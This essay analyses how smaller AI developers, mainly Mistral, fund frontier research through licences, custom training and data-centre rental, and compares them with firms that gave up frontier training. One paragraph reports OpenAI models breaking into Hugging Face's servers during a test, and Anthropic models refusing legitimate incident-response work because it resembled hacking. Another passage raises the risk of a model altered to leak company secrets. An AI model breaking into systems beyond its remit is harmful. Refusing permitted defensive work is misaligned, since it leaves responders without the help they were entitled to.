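The growth rates start from Mistral's December target and from double the other two companies' first-half 2026 revenue. They are too low because they don't account for the new shares all three will have to issue.

Mistral's investors need its sales to double every year for five years, with a four-in-five chance that this does not happen. The bet is ambitious but not foolish, since Mistral planned to more than double its sales in 2026. Z.ai's June valuation is much harder to defend. To justify it, Z.ai's revenue in the lucky outcome would have to reach twice what Anthropic was earning in October, in a market where Anthropic and OpenAI already compete.

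Revenue growth has so far supported the investors' optimism. Soon after the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax listed, the South China Morning Post cited HSBC analysts who saw strong demand and fast revenue growth at both. In the first half of 2026, Z.ai's revenue did rise fivefold and MiniMax's almost fourfold. Z.ai says it doubled its average price for metered access during the year, so its growth did not come from discounts. But The Standard notes that Alibaba, ByteDance and Moonshot are cutting prices.

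The share prices offer some evidence for the other explanation. Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026) reports that both shares lost about half their value in two weeks in June, shortly before large early investors could first sell. Investors had known that date since January, so careful ones should have allowed for it long before. Z.ai's price then rose 51% in three trading days. 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026), a one-line bulletin, reports that MiniMax's shares jumped 48% and Z.ai's 20% on the morning of 4 December, but gives no reason. The July fall is more ambiguous, because a strong new model from Moonshot does make its rivals less valuable, though perhaps not by 28% in a day.

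Careful investors keep funding a company that disappoints them, but at a lower valuation, while investors who were following the crowd leave. A lower valuation therefore does not by itself show that funding will stop. The best evidence would come from a fundraising after bad news. If Mistral missed its December sales target and still raised money at a valuation of, say, €12 billion, that would suggest that its backers are judging its chances. If it could not raise money at any reasonable valuation, or only Nvidia and public investors took part, the pessimists would have a much stronger case.

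MiniMax's bonds fall due in 2027. If its shares are below HK$335 then, it will have to find $833 million to repay them, and the terms investors offer for replacing that money will show how much they still believe in the company. Z.ai's Shanghai listing could also test investors' confidence, since the company planned it when its shares cost more than three times their October price.

Lenders' decisions are also informative, because a bank gains nothing extra if a developer becomes as successful as Anthropic and so has less reason than a shareholder to be overoptimistic. The banks that lent to Mistral could count on Nvidia as a user of the data centre. A similar loan to a smaller developer with no such customer, secured only on the chips and the developer's own sales, would be better evidence that its business can cover its costs.

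## Selling computing capacity and custom work, or giving up frontier training

A smaller developer that cannot rely on investors indefinitely needs customers who will pay for something other than the best model. Developers serve such customers through several kinds of business, which differ in how much money they leave for research. Some of these businesses do not require training a large model at all.

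### What a smaller developer can sell

Installing models on customers' own machines probably earns the highest margin. A bank, for example, pays for a licence and support, then runs the model in its own data centre and pays for the chips and electricity itself. Most of Mistral's customers run its models on their own hardware or in their own cloud accounts, according to the company's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). Reuters reported in May 2025 that private installations made up about 85% of Cohere's business and earned margins of about 80%. But a fixed licence fee does not rise when the customer's staff use the model more.

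Customers can also pay to have a model trained further on their own documents, code or records. Mistral sells this service as Forge. It trained Large 4 with the same software it offers Forge customers, so an improvement made for one helps the other. Custom training therefore competes with frontier research less than other paid work does, though it still takes up researchers' time.

Many customers need help deploying a model, so developers place engineers with them for months at a time. Suppose a client pays $500,000 a year for an engineer who costs $300,000, leaving the developer $200,000. Funding $1 billion of research a year this way would take 5,000 engineers, several times Mistral's staff. Placing engineers makes more sense as a way to win licence customers than as a way to fund research.

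Small specialised models are cheap to train. Mistral's OCR 4 reads scanned documents, its Voxtral models handle speech, and Shieldstral, which has 3 billion parameters, screens text and images for harmful content. Mistral reports that Shieldstral beats models up to seven times its size. In *Mistral closes in on Big AI rivals* (Bellan, 2025), Mistral co-founder Guillaume Lample describes customers who move to small models tuned for their own task. But such models earn little when sold by the token. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* lists the company's cheapest model at $0.04 per million tokens. At that price, $10 million of sales would take 250 trillion tokens.

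A developer with its own data centre can rent out chips, or run other companies' open-weight models and charge for access. CoreWeave, an American company that specialises in renting out AI chips, reported adjusted operating margins of about 16% for much of 2025, before interest on its debt.

| Business | Margin | Sales needed for $1 billion of research |
|---|---|---|
| Models on customers' own machines | 80% (Cohere, 2025) | $1.3 billion |
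| Engineers placed with clients | 40% (the example above) | $2.5 billion |
| Metered access to open-weight models | 20% to 40% (UBS, Chinese developers) | $2.5 billion to $5 billion |
| Renting out chips | 16% (CoreWeave, 2025) | $6.3 billion |

The comparison is a little unfair to chip rental, because CoreWeave's margin is calculated after staff and office costs and the other margins are not. Even so, a billion dollars of licence sales would leave far more for research than a billion dollars of rental income, and Mistral reports the two as a single total.

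### Why some customers pay for control

Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that an American export-control order in June 2026 made Anthropic cut customers off from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. Companies that had built their work around either model had to stop or switch. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded.

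Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was now the top request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. Stock has an interest in saying so, and Microsoft's behaviour is better evidence of demand. In July, Microsoft and Mistral (2026) announced that customers could run Mistral's models with no outside connection on Azure Local, a version of Microsoft's cloud software for the customer's own premises. Microsoft presumably expects people to buy it. But Patience (2026), in *Microsoft and Mistral Expand Ties*, points out that Microsoft described Mistral as one option among several and also wanted the computing capacity.

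Demand for models that customers can control does not always help Mistral. In July, during a test, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face's staff first tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because it resembled hacking. They then switched to an open model from Z.ai, a Chinese developer, because they needed one that they could run themselves and that would not refuse.

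Control is also only partial. Dastin, in *Microsoft to fund Mistral's European AI expansion in multibillion-dollar deal*, notes that Mistral's data centres depend on chips designed by the American company Nvidia. The US government could not easily switch off chips already in France, but it could block new deliveries.

Customers who want control may not need Mistral to train models. A European company could download a Chinese model, run it in a French data centre under French law, and offer most of the same protection without paying for any research. Stock objected that China might restrict exports of its models in future, and that a developer could have altered a model so that it leaks a company's secrets. Export restrictions would affect only future models, since customers would keep those they already had. Testing can reduce the risk of leaks but not remove it, because nobody can yet read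 a model's parameters and be sure how it will behave.

### How Mistral came to sell computing capacity

Arthur Mensch, who had worked at Google DeepMind, started Mistral in Paris in April 2023 with Lample and Timothée Lacroix, both from Meta. Their first model, Mistral 7B, had 7 billion parameters and did better than a Meta model almost twice its size on the tests they published. Anyone could download and use it for free. Mistral first became known for getting good results with little computing.

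Coinspeaker's *Microsoft Invests in French Startup Mistral AI to Foster AI Innovation* reports that in February 2024 Microsoft made a small investment in Mistral and agreed to let it train its next models in Microsoft's data centres. Under the July 2026 deal, Microsoft instead pays for capacity in Mistral's data centres. Mistral will supply it with thousands of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, and Microsoft's cloud customers will be able to build software on them. Microsoft took no new shares in Mistral. Mensch would not give Dastin the details of the deal.

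Mistral also sells computing capacity to industrial companies, some of it before the buildings exist, according to TNW's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*. Customers commit for several years to buy European Compute Units, which give them access to Mistral's machines. The shipping group CMA CGM and the travel-technology company Amadeus have publicly backed the plan. Mistral wants 1 gigawatt of capacity by 2030. Its site at Bruyères-le-Châtel has 44 megawatts of capacity for 13,800 chips, so a gigawatt would support about 314,000 chips of the same kind. At the $60,000 a chip that Mistral paid there, they would cost almost $19 billion, more than five times the September round.

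Mistral also offers Vibe and Studio, which customers use to build and run their own AI agents. It has bought Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up that simulates physical processes for industry.

On 11 August 2026, Mistral also began hosting other developers' models, starting with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. This was a reasonable choice, since Mistral had nothing comparable at the time. Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) had ranked it first among open-weight models in June, with a score of 51 against 44 for the next best. Hosting GLM-5.2 keeps customers on Mistral's machines who might otherwise leave, and Mistral doesn't have to train the model.

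It also weakens the argument that European customers should avoid Chinese models. Two months after Mistral put GLM-5.2 on its platform, Stock was warning companies about the risks of such models. Someone could defend both positions, since a model in Mistral's data centre is easier to monitor than one on a Chinese server, but hosting it there would not remove a hidden flaw in its parameters.

Le Recul's *Mistral héberge désormais un modèle chinois* adds that Z.ai has been on an American trade blacklist since January 2025, and that four days after Mistral's announcement Washington said it would ask its partners to choose sides. It also notes that Mistral's own flagship had used a Chinese design since December 2025. Borrowing a published design is common and saves research money, but it means that "sovereign" describes who runs the system rather than who invented it.

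### Whether Mistral has left its original aim

French commentators had begun to treat Mistral as having lost the race for the best models. In June 2026, Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* said the company had clearly fallen behind, even more so since Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and suggested that it might find a different market.

Mistral AI replied in September, when it raised €3 billion, that the money would "significantly expand" its frontier research, which it describes as the foundation for its infrastructure and products. On this view, the company can sell data-centre capacity and custom work because it can train models, and those sales help pay for the next model.

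Large 4 settles part of this dispute, because Mistral would not have trained a trillion-parameter model from scratch if it had given up on large models. Mistral previewed Large 4 in October and released it in full on the 29th. It scores 26 on Artificial Analysis's current index, compared with 5 for Medium 3.5, the model Mistral was promoting in July. Maier judges Large 4 the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

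Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, and Stock told Nolan it was also the best for cybersecurity. The table compares these claims with the scores Mistral published at release, overall scores from Artificial Analysis (2026), and a closed-model coding score from Nolan.

| Test | Large 4 | Best Chinese model with released weights | A leading closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall index | 26 | 32 (GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
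| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding agents working in a terminal | 41% | 40% (GLM-5.3) | 60.9% (Claude Mythos 5.1) |
| FrontierCode 2.0, changes that a project's maintainer would accept | 19.7% | 19.3% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | – |
| Cyber Index, finding and repairing software flaws | 51% | 57% (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) | – |

Mistral's coding claim is defensible but rests on narrow leads, one of a single point and the other of less than half a point. Small differences in how testers run a model can change its score by more than that. Two days before Mistral's release, Artificial Analysis ran FrontierCode with its own software and gave the October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 28%, well above the figure in Mistral's chart. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had scored 67% on Terminal-Bench, though Moonshot had not yet released its weights.

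Mistral's own chart contradicts the cybersecurity claim. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, at 56%, also beats Large 4 there.

Mistral's Large 4 did better when people compared code without knowing which model wrote it. They preferred it to GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 in 64% of cases, to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 56%, and to Claude Opus 5.5 in 22%. Mistral published these figures itself, from a comparison by Surge AI.

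Large 4's running cost is a problem for anyone who buys access by the token. LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called cost the preview's biggest defect. The finished model costs about half as much, at $2.06 per task in Artificial Analysis's index, down from $4.21. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 per task and scores 55. Customers who care only about quality and price have no reason to choose Large 4, so Mistral's sales of it depend almost entirely on customers who want control or have another reason not to buy from OpenAI.

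Mistral has also changed the terms on which it gives models away. In December 2025, Mistral (2025) released its whole Mistral 3 family under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets any cloud company sell access to the models without paying Mistral. Large 4's licence makes such companies pay. The new terms are a little less open than Mistral's original ones, but they close off the most obvious way a developer that publishes its weights loses revenue, which is other companies selling access to its models for nothing in return.

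So the critics were right that Mistral is well behind on models, but wrong if they meant that it had stopped trying to compete. Stock said the company trained Large 4 on a 10-megawatt cluster. OpenAI had about 1,900 megawatts at the end of 2025, for research and customers together. Mistral has not said how it will divide its new capacity between customers and its own researchers. That division will be better evidence than any announcement of whether frontier research is still the company's foundation.

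### Whether renting out chips pays for research

A developer can use each chip for its own research or rent it out, but not both at once. Renting out some chips pays for research only if it earns the developer enough to cover the cost of running the others.

The arithmetic is simple if the developer would otherwise rent out its whole data centre. Let p be the rent for a chip-hour, c its full cost and f the share of chips kept for research. The data centre breaks even when:

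(1 − f) × p = c, so f = (p − c) ÷ p

A developer that rents out the rest of its chips can therefore keep a share equal to its rental margin for research at no net cost. With a 16% margin, a developer with 13,800 chips could keep about 2,200.

Interest would take most of that margin. Suppose Mistral's 13,800 chips each earn $4 an hour, around the clock, all year. Rent would come to about $484 million, and a 16% margin would leave $77 million. At 8%, interest on the $830 million loan would cost $66 million in the first year, cutting the margin to 2%, enough to keep about 300 chips for research. If Mistral earned 30% before interest, it would have $79 million left after interest and could keep about 2,250 chips. Large 4's training run used 3,800 chips for two months, and Mistral could repeat it on those 2,250 chips in about three and a half months.

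Renting out capacity can help Mistral in ways the formula leaves out. Microsoft's commitment may let Mistral borrow for capacity it could not otherwise have financed. Nvidia may also charge less per chip for a larger order. When a contract ends, Mistral could use some of the chips for its own research, though they would be several years old by then.

Selling computing capacity and custom work also divides a company's attention. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) praises Mistral for building several sources of revenue, but warns that it must make models, computing and applications work together without taking on the constraints of all three. Data-centre companies compete on how cheaply they can buy power and borrow money, skills that a research laboratory does not need.

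SpaceX is a harder case because it sells computing capacity to its direct rivals. Elon Musk merged xAI, the developer of Grok, into SpaceX in early 2026. Epoch AI reports that SpaceX has since overhauled its business model to rent out some of its data-centre capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month.

That rent comes to $15 billion a year, about thirty times the estimated cost of training Grok 4. Even at CoreWeave's margin, it would leave $2.4 billion, enough money for nearly five such runs.

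SpaceX's researchers plainly could have had far more chips without the rental to Anthropic. At $2 per H100-hour, $1.25 billion a month rents about 860,000 H100 equivalents, and at $4 it rents about 430,000. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's AI laboratory was using about 615,000 in total at the end of 2025, so even the lower figure is 70% of that number. SpaceX has built quickly since then, so the rental does not mean that its researchers lost most of their chips.

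SpaceX may have rented out the capacity because Grok had too few users to fill it and the chips would otherwise have been idle. It may also have decided that Anthropic would make better use of the chips than its own laboratory. Grok 4 was among the best models when it came out in July 2025, but by October 2026 no Grok model led any of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis's index. The rental looks like a response to that decline. It probably did not cause the decline, because the laboratory was already fifth in computing at the end of 2025, before the Anthropic contract.

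SpaceX could end its deal with Anthropic on 90 days' notice and return the chips to its own researchers. Mistral has less freedom, since its customers sign for several years and its lenders count on their payments. But Mistral is building the capacity it rents out partly for that purpose, backed by customers' commitments, so renting it out is closer to funding research than to replacing it. The test for both companies is whether researchers or customers get the chips when they are scarce.

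### Developers that stopped or changed course

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI made deals with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, respectively, between March and August 2024. Each company carried on without its leaders and gave up building frontier models.

| Company | Raised before the change | Reported licence payment | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | about $1.5 billion | $650 million | Microsoft |
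| Adept | about $415 million | $330 million | Amazon |
| Character.AI | about $190 million | $2.7 billion | Google |

Inflection had built a friendly chatbot, Pi, and a large cluster of Nvidia chips. In its announcement, the company described the change as a move into custom models for businesses. Sean White, the new chief executive, told TechCrunch in November 2024 that Inflection would no longer compete to build the next generation of models. The money it had raised would have covered about a year and a half of research compute at $1 billion a year, the rate assumed for Mistral.

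Adept, which was building software agents that could operate other programs, gave the plainest explanation of the three. It said that continuing to build both a general model and an agent product would have meant spending much of its attention on raising money for the model. Amazon hired Adept's chief executive, David Luan, who then led a new Amazon laboratory working on agents. Adept kept a small staff and continued with the agent product.

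Character.AI had a popular app where people talk to invented characters. Dominic Perella, who became interim chief executive, told the Financial Times that training frontier models had become too expensive even for a very well-funded start-up. The company switched to open-weight models from other developers and kept its users. Google rehired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer, and paid about fourteen times what Character.AI had raised. The payment in Adept's deal was slightly less than its investors had put in. Google was evidently paying for particular people at least as much as for a model.

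Aleph Alpha, based in Heidelberg, was Germany's rival to OpenAI and made the same promises of European control that Mistral makes now. In November 2023 it announced more than $500 million of funding, although much of that was research grants and orders rather than money for shares. Less than a year later its founder, Jonas Andrulis, told Bloomberg that having a European language model was not enough of a business to justify the investment. Aleph Alpha then moved to software that helps governments and companies run models from any developer. Andrulis stepped down as chief executive in 2025, as the Schwarz Group, an early investor that owns Lidl, took a larger role.

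Aleph Alpha is the most worrying precedent for Mistral, because it targeted the same customers. The main differences are that Mistral has raised several times as much money and was selling control after the June 2026 suspension had shown customers why they might want it.

The Israeli company AI21 Labs had raised about $336 million by the end of 2023. It never announced that it was giving up frontier training and kept releasing its Jamba models, but in 2025 it focused on Maestro, a system that plans a task and checks the results. The company argued that language models alone were too unreliable for business use. In December 2025 the newspaper Calcalist reported that Nvidia was in advanced talks to buy AI21 for $2 billion to $3 billion, mainly for its staff.

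Cohere, which had raised about $1.6 billion by late 2025, was in a sense the earliest to change course, because it never pursued consumers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has said repeatedly that the company is not trying to build artificial general intelligence. It trains its own models to be cheap to install, and its Command A model, released in March 2025, runs on two chips. Cohere still develops general-purpose models, but it can make sales without winning benchmarks.

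### What the known cases leave out

All six companies found that a good model was not enough by itself to pay for the next one. The three that stopped outright in 2024 had also raised far less than Mistral has since raised. This suggests that a developer needs a few billion dollars to continue, but the causation may run the other way, since investors give more money to developers whose models already look promising.

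The reasons companies give are also weak evidence. An executive who has just sold the staff to Google would rather blame the price of chips than admit that users preferred a rival's model. The buyers' offers may have mattered more than the cost of training, since a company that could keep raising money might still accept fourteen times what investors had put in.

Companies that stop training without announcing it create a bias in the opposite direction. Suppose that 40 developers start training general-purpose models. Three years later, ten are still doing so, six have made well-publicized exits, and 24 have stopped without an announcement. An observer who knows only about the first two groups would put the survival rate at 63%, when it is actually 25%. The real numbers are unknown, partly because a company can stop training from scratch, adapt an open-weight model instead and keep its old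 product names.

Inflection, Adept and Character.AI are also dated examples, because they gave up frontier training when matching the best models meant paying for something close to a full frontier run. Mistral's main run for Large 4 probably cost about $22 million, which any of the three could have afforded in 2024. They would still have had to pay for the research around it and find customers for a model that was a year behind. Mistral found customers because they wanted to keep control of their systems. Users of Inflection's chatbot and Character.AI's invented companions had no such reason to stay with a model the company had trained itself.
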